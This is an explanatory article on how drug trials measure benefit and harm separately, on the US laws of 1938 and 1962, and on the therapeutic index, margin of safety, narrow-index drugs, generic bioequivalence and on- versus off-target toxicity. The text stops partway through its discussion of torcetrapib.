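# Separate efficacy and safety endpoints in drug evaluation, and the therapeutic index

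## Why benefit and harm are measured separately

Drug evaluation means finding out what a medicine does to the people who take it and using that evidence to decide whether a company may sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision. Investigators gather evidence about efficacy, the benefit that a drug produces under trial conditions, and about safety, meaning the harm that comes with the drug. They usually collect both kinds of evidence in the same trial and from the same patients, but they define, count and analyse them by different rules. Benefit is weighed against harm only after that. The therapeutic index, an older idea from pharmacology, makes a related comparison by dividing the dose that poisons half of a population by the dose that helps half.

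### The randomised trial

A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway, so researchers compare patients who take it with patients who don't. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm gets the new drug and another gets a control, which may be a placebo (a dummy treatment with no active ingredient) or the standard treatment. Because assignment is random, the arms should be similar in age, severity of illness and everything else, including traits nobody thought to record. A difference in outcome too large to attribute to chance is then evidence that the drug caused it. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the investigators know who is getting which treatment, so their expectations should affect both arms equally.

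An endpoint is an outcome, defined before the trial, on which the investigators compare the arms, such as death within five years or the change in a pain score after twelve weeks. The claim of efficacy depends on the primary endpoint, which the investigators write into the protocol, the trial's written plan, before they see any results. Otherwise a company could test many outcomes and pick one that happened to succeed. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time when the drug does nothing. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of passing on a single outcome, but about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing on at least one of twenty independent outcomes.

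The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Phases of an investigation*, divides trials into three successive phases that may overlap. Phase 1 is the first use of the drug in humans, generally in 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Investigators study how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, they run controlled studies in people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to see whether the drug works for that disease and what its common short-term risks are. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand people and must supply the remaining evidence on effectiveness and safety for an overall judgement. Studies after approval, when the drug is on sale and many more people are taking it, are customarily called phase 4, though that regulation doesn't use the term. Investigators therefore look for toxicity before they have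 much reason to think that the drug works.

### The two halves of a trial report

In the efficacy part of a trial report, the investigators name one or a few outcomes and then test the hypothesis that the arms differ on them.

Trial planners cannot name every safety endpoint in advance, because they do not know all the harms a drug might cause. Nobody planning a trial of a sedative in the 1950s would have listed missing limbs in newborn children as an endpoint. So planners collect everything that goes wrong with anyone in the trial and look afterwards for events that are more common among those who took the drug. Where earlier evidence points to a particular harm, they can also make it an endpoint, with its own definition and planned comparison, but the open search continues. A safety table may list a hundred kinds of event, and by the arithmetic above, some of them will be more common in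 the drug arm by chance alone. An unplanned difference is therefore often worth following up, but it seldom proves that the drug caused the harm.

Efficacy and safety analyses also include different people. For efficacy, investigators normally analyse everyone randomised, grouped by assigned treatment, even those who never took a dose. This group is called the intention-to-treat population. For safety, they analyse everyone who took at least one dose, usually grouped by the treatment they actually received.

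A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 1,000 people to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo, and 400 of the placebo group recover. In the drug group, 100 people change their minds and never start. Of the 900 who take the drug, 540 recover (60%) and 90 get a rash (10%). Of the 100 who don't, 40 recover and none gets a rash. Across everyone assigned to the drug, the recovery rate is 58% and the rash rate is 9%, so including the people who never started makes both the benefit and the harm look smaller. A cautious analyst can accept understating the benefit, because that error counts against the drug. But understating the harm would make the drug look safer than it is, so the safety analysis leaves out people who never took it.

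A more important reason to keep everyone in the efficacy analysis is that people who give up a treatment tend to differ from those who stay on it. If the hundred who never started had been the sickest in the drug arm, excluding them would leave a healthier drug group to compare with the full placebo group, and even an inert drug would seem to work. The safety analysis has some of the same risk, since its groups are no longer exactly the randomized ones. Because the two analyses can include different people, the benefit and harm rates in one report can also have different denominators, which readers should check before comparing them.

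### Adverse events and adverse reactions

The basic unit for measuring safety is the adverse event. The Code of Federal Regulations section *IND safety reporting* (IND stands for investigational new drug) defines this as anything medically bad that happens to a person in connection with taking a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A leg broken in a road accident during the trial can count. The regulation also defines two narrower terms. A suspected adverse reaction is an adverse event for which there is a reasonable possibility, backed by some evidence, that the drug was the cause. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the drug caused.

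Trials record a wide range of adverse events because doctors often cannot tell whether the drug caused a particular one. A heart attack in a 70-year-old man, for example, may be due to the drug or to his age. Investigators therefore record the event, grade its severity, and leave most of the question of cause to later evidence. The evidence needed depends on the event. A single case can be enough if the event is uncommon and known to be strongly linked to drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or a few cases may also be enough if the event has no such link but is otherwise rare in the people treated, such as a ruptured tendon. For events that the disease itself commonly causes, the sponsor, usually the company behind the drug, has to find that they occur more often in the treated group than in a control group.

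The same regulation separates endpoints from safety reports. If death is a trial endpoint, the sponsor reports deaths as the protocol specifies and does not ordinarily send FDA a separate safety report on each one. The exception is a serious and unexpected event with evidence that the drug caused it. The regulation's example is a death from anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, which the sponsor must report as a suspected adverse reaction even though it also counts towards the endpoint. The same event can therefore count in measuring both benefit and harm. When survival is the endpoint, the result already reflects the number of patients the drug saved minus the number it killed.

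### The laws of 1938 and 1962

American law came to require the two kinds of evidence a quarter of a century apart, and each time after a disaster.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had for some time taken safely as tablets and powder. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company's chief chemist found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was poisonous, but no law required them, and selling a toxic drug was legal. FDA could seize the stock only because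 the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. According to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, manufacturers then had to prove to the agency that a drug was safe before selling it. The Act did not generally require them to prove that the drug worked.

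That requirement grew out of hearings on the price of medicines, as FDA historian John Swann describes in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Senator Estes Kefauver opened the hearings in 1959, and during them a former drug company executive remarked that some products on the market did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, which the industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed.

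The thalidomide disaster saved the bill from failure. Companies sold this sedative in more than 40 countries, and women took it for morning sickness. It stunted or prevented the growth of the long bones in unborn children. Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, while the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives more than 10,000. The US application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at FDA, in September 1960. She found its evidence closer to testimonial than to clinical research and sent it back, then resisted the company's pressure until the cause of the defects became known. Meanwhile, the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called an investigation, and they gave it to some 15,000 to 20,000 patients. According to FDA, Congress passed the amendments unanimously on 2 October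 1962, and President Kennedy signed them eight days later.

Thalidomide failed on safety, and the 1938 safety law had kept it off the American market. A requirement to prove effectiveness would probably not have stopped it, because it seemed to work well as a sedative. Yet the scandal created the political support for just such a requirement, as part of a reform that had begun with concerns about drug prices and ineffective pills. The reform's greatest effect was on the quality of evidence, because it called for adequate and well-controlled studies, which in practice came to mean randomised, double-blind trials.

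The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* now contains both requirements. FDA must refuse a drug if the applicant has not tested its safety adequately, if the tests show it to be unsafe or fail to show it to be safe, or if there is too little information to tell. A lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect is a separate ground for refusal. The standards of proof also differ: the statute requires safety tests that are adequate and use "all methods reasonably applicable", and for effect it requires adequate and well-controlled investigations, though one such trial with confirmatory evidence can be enough. Trial reports have a similar division between a broad search for harms and a controlled test of benefit.

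### What "safe" means

The statute requires a drug to be both safe and effective, but safety in the legal sense already includes benefit. No drug is harmless, and nobody can state an amount of harm that would be acceptable in every medicine. FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), states that because all drugs can have adverse effects, showing that one is safe "requires a showing that the benefits of the drug outweigh its risks". Investigators measure benefit and harm separately, and FDA judges them together, for a stated use and a stated group of patients, in a structured written comparison called the Benefit-Risk Framework.

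This reading predates the guidance. Even before 1962, FDA considered effectiveness when a drug was for a life-threatening disease or was so toxic that only its usefulness could justify the risk. The leading court case concerned Laetrile, a substance from fruit kernels that its sellers promoted as a cancer treatment. Terminally ill patients sued for access to it, and a federal appeals court held that "safe" and "effective" had no reasonable application to people who would die regardless of treatment. Justice Marshall (1979), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Rutherford*, disagreed, holding that both terms apply to the terminally ill as they do to everyone else. He wrote that FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk, and he cited a 1941 statement to that effect by the head of its drug division.

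A sugar pill sold as a cancer treatment would cause no excess of adverse events in a trial against placebo, but it would fail because it has no effect. Marshall's opinion implies that the pill is also unsafe. An otherwise harmless drug becomes dangerous when it does not do what its seller claims, because a patient with a curable cancer may take it instead of a treatment that works and lose the chance of a cure before the mistake is clear. (The Court left open whether Laetrile itself might one day prove effective.) The pill's table of adverse events would not include the harm from missing effective treatment.

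The next example, also with invented numbers, is a toxic drug that cures. Of 100 patients with an aggressive cancer, 10 would be alive after five years without treatment and 60 with the drug. The drug causes serious adverse reactions in half of the 100 patients and kills five, who are included in the 40 deaths. Regulators would reject a headache tablet that did this much harm, but they would probably approve this drug if no better treatment for the cancer existed.

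Now suppose that doctors want to give the same drug to 100 people with a slow-growing tumour that would kill only two of them within five years if left untreated. The drug shrinks every tumour, so it scores 100% on an endpoint of tumour shrinkage, but it still kills five people. The FDA would have to refuse it for this use, even though its efficacy result looks flawless and its harm rate is no worse than the one the agency accepted before. A single net score from the first trial would have been of little use for this second decision, because the value of the benefit changed while the harm stayed the same.

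## The therapeutic index and the margin of safety

The rates of benefit and harm in a trial report apply to the dose the patients took. Doubling that dose may help more patients and will probably harm more, but the two rates seldom increase equally. Choosing a dose is easy only when effective doses are well below toxic ones. The therapeutic index expresses this gap as a ratio of two doses, taken from the dose-response curves for benefit and harm. The margin of safety is a stricter ratio taken from the same curves.

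### From Ehrlich's ratio to the LD50

In the first decade of the twentieth century, the German physician Paul Ehrlich wanted a chemical that would bind to microbes and kill them without harming human cells. He compared the smallest dose of a compound that cured an infected animal with the largest dose an animal could tolerate. Ehrlich divided the curative dose by the tolerated dose, so a smaller ratio was better. Some later sources also use this inverse of the modern ratio.

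One of Ehrlich's starting points was atoxyl, an arsenic compound with some activity against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Its name means "nontoxic", but it blinded up to a fifth of patients, according to *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940*. Later research put its therapeutic index close to one, meaning that the smallest dose that would clear the parasites was close to a fatal one. Doctors kept using it because it was cheap, easy to inject and stable in the tropics. Ehrlich's chemists made a long series of related compounds, and the 606th preparation his laboratory tested became Salvarsan, a treatment for syphilis. More than 20,000 patients had received it by the end of 1910, according to the James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms*.

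Ehrlich's two doses were hard to determine because animals of one species do not all die from the same dose of a poison. Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, made this objection to the "minimal lethal dose", then the usual measure of a poison's strength. Trevan worked at the Wellcome laboratories in Kent on drugs such as digitalis and insulin, whose strength chemists had to test on animals because nobody could obtain them chemically pure. When he injected cocaine into mice, 0.3 mg per 20 grams of body weight killed none of 20 animals, 0.5 mg killed about 55%, and 0.8 mg killed all 20. Different researchers could therefore report any dose in that range as the minimal lethal one. The range also differed between poisons. The dose certain to kill was about 3.9 times the highest tolerated dose for cocaine in mice, 4.8 times for digitalis in frogs and about 20 times for dysentery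 toxin in mice.

Trevan explained the slope of these curves by differences between individuals. Each animal has its own lethal dose, so 0.5 mg kills every animal whose lethal dose is 0.5 mg or less. He proposed describing a poison by the dose that kills half of a large group, which he called the LD50. A researcher can find it by injecting groups with doses near the middle of the curve, without mapping the rest. Death was also a convenient endpoint. The Canadian reference page *What does LD50 mean?* points out that it allows comparison between chemicals that poison the body in very different ways. Chance had a large effect on small experiments, however. Trevan calculated that if a researcher gave exactly the LD50 to groups of 30 mice, the share that died would be between about 23% and 77% in all but one group in 371.

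### Two curves and their ratio

Pharmacologists extended the idea from death to other effects. The ED50 is the dose at which half of a population shows the desired effect, and the TD50 is the dose at which half shows a stated toxic effect. Both are midpoints of S-shaped dose-response curves, for which a common formula is

P = 1 / (1 + (D50/D)^h)

Here P is the share of people who show the effect at dose D, D50 is the midpoint, and h is the steepness of the curve. When D equals D50, the fraction in the inner brackets is 1 and P is one half. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as

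P / (1 − P) = (D/D50)^h

The left side is the odds of showing the effect. Doubling the dose multiplies those odds by 2^h, which is 16 when h is 4 and about 2.8 when h is 1.5.

The same curve can describe the size of an effect rather than the share of people who show it. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* proposes modelling both a tumour's response to a cancer drug and the damage to healthy organs as Emax × C^n/(EC50^n + C^n), where C is the tissue's exposure to the drug, Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, and EC50 is the exposure that produces half that effect. Dividing the numerator and denominator by C^n gives the formula above, multiplied by Emax.

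A drug has one dose-response curve for benefit and another for toxicity, and its therapeutic index is the ratio of their midpoints, TD50/ED50. UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index* gives the example of a drug with a TD50 of 200 mg and an ED50 of 20 mg, which has an index of 10. Older animal studies used LD50/ED50, which usually makes a drug look safer because most drugs cause serious toxicity well below the lethal dose.

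Patients don't take a drug in the hope of being in the luckier half, so toxicologists also compare the two ends of the curves that matter most in treatment. The margin of safety divides TD01, the dose toxic to 1% of people, by ED99, the dose effective in 99%. The odds of an effect are 99 to 1 at the 99% point and 1 to 99 at the 1% point. Solving the rearranged formula for the dose therefore gives

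ED99 = ED50 × 99^(1/h_E) and TD01 = TD50 / 99^(1/h_T)

where h_E is the slope for efficacy and h_T the slope for toxicity. Dividing TD01 by ED99 gives

margin of safety = therapeutic index / 99^(1/h_E + 1/h_T)

The index contains neither slope, and the margin depends on both.

### The same index with different slopes

Two hypothetical drugs, A and B, each have an ED50 of 10 mg and a TD50 of 100 mg, so each has a therapeutic index of 10. Both have an efficacy slope of 4. They differ only in the toxicity slope, which is 4 for A and 1.5 for B.

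| Dose (mg) | Helped by either drug | Harmed by A | Harmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 31.5 | 99% | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 94% | 74% |

The dose that works in 99% of people is about 31.5 mg for both drugs. Drug A's TD01 is 31.7 mg, so its margin is about 1.0, and a dose that treats almost everyone harms about one person in a hundred. Drug B's TD01 is 4.7 mg, so its margin is about 0.15, and the dose that helps 99% harms about 15%. With these slopes, Drug B would need a therapeutic index of about 67 to have a margin of 1.

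At 200 mg, an overdose of twenty times the ED50, drug A harms 94% of people and drug B harms 74%. A's toxicity curve is steeper, so it stays low up to a higher dose and then rises faster. No single ratio could show both that B is more dangerous at treatment doses and that A is more dangerous in an overdose.

If Trevan's tolerated and certainly lethal doses stand for 1% and 99% mortality, his ratios correspond to slopes (h) between about 3 and 7. A slope of 1.5 is shallower than any of these, but it may be realistic for patients, who differ in age, illness and other medicines far more than a batch of mice does. Trevan expected inbred animals to give steeper curves than casual stock.

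UC Davis presents the margin of safety as the remedy for the therapeutic index, which ignores slope. The margin better describes what a doctor needs to know, but it is much harder to measure. Researchers learn most about a curve near its middle, where many subjects respond and many don't, and Trevan advised them to concentrate on doses that kill between 25% and 75%. TD01 and ED99 lie at the ends, where few experiments have enough subjects, so a published margin often depends on the curve's formula holding where nobody has observed it. Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, argue that the whole curve describes a poison better than either its LD50 or its slope, and that classifying chemicals by LD50 alone may mean little.

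### From dose to blood exposure

Dose is also a poor guide to how much of a drug reaches the heart or the liver. The share of an oral dose that enters the bloodstream, called its bioavailability, ranges from 4% to 89% for tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the immune system from rejecting a transplanted organ. At those extremes, the same capsule delivers 22 times as much drug on one occasion as on another. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* (Tyson, Park and colleagues, 2020) cites this variation as one reason doctors have trouble keeping the drug at the right level.

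Drug developers therefore prefer to calculate the index from exposure, the amount of drug in the blood over time. They can use the peak concentration, the lowest concentration between doses, or the area under the concentration-time curve (AUC), which measures total exposure. The right measure depends on the harm, since a brief peak may trigger a seizure, while slow kidney damage may depend more on the total. Muller and Milton, as reported by Tyson and colleagues, suggest measuring exposure at steady state, when the body removes as much drug between doses as each dose adds. A drug that accumulates over several weeks could look harmless after a single dose.

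Toxicologists also use exposure to compare species, which matters because most toxicity data come from animals before any person takes the drug. They give groups of animals rising doses to find the highest dose with no observed adverse effect, the no-observed-adverse-effect level. The safety multiple is the animals' exposure at that level divided by the exposure expected in patients.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rats tolerate 30 mg per kilogram of body weight without visible harm and show liver damage at 100. The planned human dose is 200 mg a day, or about 2.9 mg per kilogram for a person weighing 70 kg. The harmless dose in rats is more than ten times the human dose per kilogram, but rats break this drug down quickly. Their AUC at that dose is 12 units, and the patients' AUC will be 10, so the true multiple is only 1.2. A developer might still go ahead if a blood test can detect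 the liver damage early and the damage heals when treatment stops, but a risk of sudden heart failure at the same multiple would be harder to accept.

A safety multiple differs from a therapeutic index because its upper figure is a dose that caused no observed harm rather than one that harmed half of the animals. This no-harm dose also depends on the design of the study. If a dose injures 5% of rats, a group of ten will show no injury about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and toxicologists may record that dose as harmless.

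The TD50 is even harder to determine in people, since investigators may not deliberately give half of the volunteers a toxic dose. Tyson and colleagues write that the index remains unknown for many drugs even after approval and wide use. They describe the index as the maximum tolerated dose divided by the lowest effective dose, which differs from the ratio of the median toxic and effective doses. Researchers have estimated the index for some older drugs, including the epilepsy drug phenytoin, from patients' routine blood tests. This method works only for drugs whose blood levels doctors already measure often, and they seldom do so for a drug that seems safe.

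### Drugs with a narrow index

The therapeutic window is the range of doses or blood concentrations that work without unacceptable toxicity. Most drugs have a wide window, according to FDA's *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, but for a small group a modest change in dose can cause treatment failure or serious harm. Digoxin, a heart medicine, is a well-known example. Tyson and colleagues report that two and a half times the normal dose can kill half of the patients who take it.

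Under the US regulation 21 CFR 320.33, a drug has a narrow therapeutic ratio if its LD50 is less than twice its ED50, or if its lowest toxic concentration in the blood is less than twice its lowest effective one. The regulation also includes the condition that safe and effective use requires careful dose adjustment and patient monitoring (Tamargo, Le Heuzey and Mabo, *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, 2015).

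FDA doesn't apply the twofold rule literally. In *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, Wenlei Jiang, an adviser in the agency's generic drugs office, lists estimated toxic-to-effective ratios of about 2 for tacrolimus, 2 to 2.7 for valproic acid, 2.5 for carbamazepine and 2.7 for phenytoin. Jiang classes all four as narrow-index drugs, though none is clearly below 2. Three other epilepsy drugs are not on the narrow list. Lamotrigine has a ratio of 10, and the table gives no ratio for levetiracetam or topiramate. The classification depends on the ratio, but just as much on what happens when the drug level is wrong, whether doctors routinely monitor it, and how finely they adjust the dose. Other authors draw the line at a ratio of 3, and many regard anything above 10 as comfortable.

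A narrow index would matter less if everyone needed the same dose. In another invented example, half of the patients clear a drug slowly, and it works in them at 5 mg and is toxic at 20 mg. The other half clear it quickly, and it works in them at 20 mg and is toxic at 80 mg. Every patient has a fourfold gap between the effective and toxic doses, but no single dose suits everyone, because the smallest dose that helps the fast group is toxic to the slow group. A trial of one fixed dose would make this drug look worse than it is.

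Doctors can deal with such differences by therapeutic drug monitoring. They measure the drug in the patient's blood, compare the result with a target range, and adjust the dose. For warfarin, which prevents clots, they instead measure how quickly the blood clots. Statistical models can improve on this trial and error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, describe methods that start from a drug's behaviour in a whole population and update the estimate for one patient with each new blood test. They consider these methods the most mature modelling tools for dosing. The evidence for newer machine-learning models comes mostly from past records.

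Monitoring blood levels helps only if patients differ mainly in how much drug reaches the blood, and Tamargo and colleagues note that it has little value if patients respond differently to the same level. For tacrolimus, the upper limit of the therapeutic window is better established than the lower one, because several studies link high levels to kidney damage but studies disagree on whether low levels lead to organ rejection.

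The narrow index also causes a problem when a patient switches from a brand-name drug to a generic. The generic's maker does not have to repeat the efficacy trials, but it must show bioequivalence, meaning that its product delivers the active ingredient into the blood at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent as the original. For most drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average exposures must lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. This range allows the same proportional difference in each direction, because 125% is 1/0.80. For narrow-index drugs, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) tightens the range for total exposure to between 90.00% and 111.11% (1/0.90). It applies the tighter range to peak concentration only where the peak is particularly important for safety, efficacy or monitoring.

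FDA's limits depend on how much exposure to the original drug varies within one person. Volunteers take both the original and the generic twice, which shows how much exposure varies on the same product. If exposure to the original varies by 10%, the limits are 90.02% to 111.08%, almost the same as the European ones. At 5% they are 94.87% to 105.41%, and above about 21% they are the ordinary 80% to 125%. Jiang gives tacrolimus's variability as 21.9%, at which FDA's limits for average exposure are no tighter than for an ordinary drug. But FDA also requires that the generic not be much more variable than the original, and it allows a smaller deviation in the drug content of each batch.

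Studies done after FDA approved Accord Healthcare's generic tacrolimus capsules indicated that they might produce a higher peak concentration than the original, Prograf. A higher peak matters because too much tacrolimus is toxic. Liu and colleagues report that FDA then changed the capsules' rating from AB, which marks a generic as equivalent to the original, to BX, which means there is not enough evidence to treat it as equivalent.

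Two generics can also each match the original but differ from each other, a problem that some authors call biocreep. If one product delivered 90% of the original's exposure and another 111.11%, a patient who switched from the first to the second would get 23% more drug. Under the ordinary range, the gap could reach 56%. Real gaps should be smaller, because the whole confidence interval, not just the average, has to fit inside the range.

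Jiang cites two reassuring observational studies that compared generic and brand-name drugs in patients starting treatment. Among 17,598 patients taking levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, similar proportions reached the target hormone level on each version. The other study, of 33,645 older patients taking warfarin, found no difference in strokes and clots, major bleeding or deaths. These studies are good evidence that a new patient can start on a generic, but they provide little evidence about switching a stable patient from one product to another.

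### What the ratio leaves out

A drug has a separate therapeutic index for each of its toxic effects. A hypothetical painkiller that relieves pain in half of patients at 10 mg might nauseate half of them at 15 mg, damage the liver in half at 200 mg and kill half at 1,000 mg. Its index would be 1.5 for nausea, 20 for liver damage and 100 for death. Open Education Alberta's *Therapeutic index* counts only side effects serious enough to require an immediate reduction in dose. That would exclude mild nausea, though someone still has to decide which effects are serious enough. The ratio for atoxyl counted patients the drug killed but not those it blinded.

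The opioid remifentanil, which anaesthetists use during surgery, has a published therapeutic index of 33,000, compared with 70 for morphine. Despite this high index, remifentanil slows breathing at clinical doses, so anaesthetists adjust the dose carefully and monitor the patient throughout. The index depends on the species, the experimental conditions and the endpoint. Opioids kill mainly by stopping breathing, so an animal on a ventilator can survive a dose that would otherwise be fatal. An index based on slowed breathing in patients breathing without a ventilator would be far smaller.

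The therapeutic index also depends on which benefit is measured. Aspirin prevents blood clots at a lower dose than is needed to relieve pain, so its index for bleeding differs between the two uses. When ED50 means the dose that produces half of the drug's own maximum effect, a drug with a small maximum effect can still have a high index because it reaches half of that effect at a low dose.

The therapeutic index does not account for how severe a harm is. A drug that causes a passing rash and one that causes liver failure can both have an index of 10, although a doctor would treat the two drugs very differently. Some harms also hardly fit a dose-response curve. A severe allergic reaction, for example, can follow a small dose in a sensitised person and never occur in others at any dose.

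The ratio also describes a drug taken alone. Diazepam, a sedative, has a published index of 100, but it becomes much more dangerous with alcohol or opioids. Other combinations change the amount of drug in the blood. For example, a medicine that blocks the enzyme that breaks down tacrolimus will raise the concentration of tacrolimus at the same dose. Older patients are especially at risk because they often take several medicines and their livers and kidneys remove drugs more slowly.

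A smooth population curve can also hide a sensitive group. Trevan considered a population in which half the animals were more sensitive than the rest. At a dose that kills half of the sensitive animals and none of the others, total mortality is 25%. With enough animals, the combined curve has a kink in the middle, but in a small experiment the points seem to fit a single curve of intermediate slope. A researcher who saw only that curve would conclude that every animal faced a moderate risk at that dose, when half faced a high risk and the rest faced none.

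When the therapeutic index is close to one, changing the dose can't make the drug both effective and safe. In such cases, the same mechanism may be killing the cancer and injuring the healthy organ, so *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* proposes delivering the drug selectively to the tumour, choosing patients by a biological marker, or targeting a different step in the same biochemical network.

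## When benefit and harm come from the same mechanism

Two drugs with the same therapeutic index can differ in how easily they can be improved. If a drug causes harm by acting on an unintended molecule, chemists may be able to make a successor without that effect. But when the harm comes from the drug's intended mechanism, a successor that works the same way may well cause the same harm.

### Targets and selectivity

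A drug's target is the molecule its designers want it to act on, usually a protein such as an enzyme or a receptor (which picks up chemical signals). Effects through the target are called on-target, and effects through any other molecule are called off-target. An on-target effect can be harmful because the same protein may have different functions in different organs.

Diphenhydramine, an old hay fever drug, blocks the receptor through which histamine makes the nose run. The same receptor helps to keep the brain awake, so the drug also makes people drowsy, which is an on-target harm in another tissue. Terfenadine, a later drug, causes much less drowsiness because it hardly enters the brain. But it also blocks a potassium channel in the heart, and this off-target effect occasionally caused fatal heart rhythm disturbances. The body normally converts almost all of a dose of terfenadine into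 fexofenadine, which blocks the histamine receptor but has little effect on the channel. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998, and companies now sell fexofenadine instead.

Neither remedy helps much when the target produces benefit and harm in the same tissue. An anticoagulant has to work in the blood, and the same blood has to clot when the patient is cut. The dose then matters more than the design of the molecule, as a simple binding formula shows:

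share of a protein occupied = C / (C + Kd)

C is the drug's concentration, and Kd is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the protein. Suppose Kd is 1 unit for the target and 100 units for a protein in the heart. At 9 units, the drug occupies 90% of the target and 8% of the heart protein. At 99 units, it occupies 99% of the target but also 50% of the heart protein. If chemists change the molecule so that its Kd for the heart protein is 10,000 units, the same 99 units occupy only 1% of the heart protein. This change improves the drug's selectivity, which is how strongly it binds to its target compared with other molecules.

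If a drug's harm and benefit come from the same target in the same tissue, both depend on the same target occupancy, and greater selectivity does not help. A safe and effective dose exists only if the benefit requires less occupancy than the harm, for example 70% rather than 95%. Chen, Jin and Day (2024), in *Use of Drug Sensitisers to Improve Therapeutic Index in Cancer*, describe the therapeutic index as a measure of a drug's selectivity for its target. This description is reasonable for off-target harm, but a perfectly selective anticoagulant can still have a narrow index.

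When a drug causes harm in a different tissue from the one it treats, doctors can also try to protect that tissue with a second drug. Some experimental cancer drugs kill tumour cells by ferroptosis, a form of cell death that depends on iron. A drug that blocks ferroptosis could protect the kidney, liver or heart, but *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* warns that it could also make the treatment less effective against the tumour. Like the original drug, the protective drug has to reach its target tissue without affecting the other.

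### Screening for off-target harm

Chen and colleagues attribute about 30% of drug development failures to excessive toxicity, so companies have good reason to look for it before a trial. They test new compounds against panels of proteins already linked to side effects. In a typical test, a technician mixes one of these proteins with a labelled molecule that binds it, then adds the candidate drug at a high concentration. If the candidate displaces more than half of the labelled molecule, the laboratory repeats the test over a range of concentrations to measure how strongly the candidate binds. *Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes and colleagues, 2012), written by scientists from four large drug companies, recommended a minimum panel of 44 proteins.

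One protein on such panels is the serotonin receptor 5-HT2B, whose activation can thicken the heart valves. Pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, activated it and left the American market after doctors found valve damage in patients. Chen and colleagues cite pergolide as an example of severe toxicity that a therapeutic index did not reveal and that became apparent only in large populations. Laboratories can now use a binding test to detect this risk before anyone takes a drug, but they must also check whether the drug activates the receptor or only blocks it.

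Terfenadine blocks a potassium channel called hERG, named after the human gene that encodes it. At the end of each heartbeat, the channel lets potassium out of the heart muscle cells, which resets them electrically for the next beat. A drug that blocks hERG delays this reset, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram and can lead to a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes. To test for this effect, researchers seal a fine glass pipette onto a cell engineered to make the human channel, control the cell's voltage, and measure how much the current falls as they add more of the drug. From these measurements they calculate the IC50, the concentration that halves the current.

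To interpret an IC50, researchers must compare it with the drug's concentration in patients. Redfern and colleagues (2003) compared drugs that had caused torsades with drugs that hadn't, and suggested a provisional thirtyfold margin between the IC50 and the highest concentration of unbound drug in the blood. A hypothetical drug with an IC50 of 3 micromolar and a peak unbound concentration of 0.05 micromolar has a margin of 60, well above that threshold. If another medicine blocks the drug's breakdown and raises the peak twentyfold, the margin falls to 3. Terfenadine was most dangerous when patients also took the antifungal drug ketoconazole, which blocks its breakdown in this way.

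The assay also gives false positives. Verapamil, a heart drug, blocks hERG at concentrations close to those in patients but rarely causes torsades, probably because it also blocks calcium channels and the two effects partly cancel out. Panels can miss harms because they detect only the effects that somebody thought to test.

### Torcetrapib and its successors

Pfizer's torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles, often called good cholesterol, to LDL, the bad kind, so it should raise HDL and lower LDL. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took the statin atorvastatin with either torcetrapib or a placebo. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported that after a year torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72.1% and lowered LDL by 24.9%, but had also raised systolic blood pressure,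 the higher of the two usual readings, by 5.4 mmHg.

Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, after 93 people on torcetrapib and 59 on placebo had died. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates in the two arms, was 1.58 for death and 1.25 for major cardiovascular events. Patients on torcetrapib also had lower blood potassium and more aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the body retain salt.

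These results alone could not show whether the harm came from blocking CETP or from some other effect of torcetrapib. Laboratory work suggested another effect. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure in ordinary mice, which have no CETP to block, and made adrenal cells release aldosterone. Anacetrapib, a chemically different CETP inhibitor from Merck, did neither.

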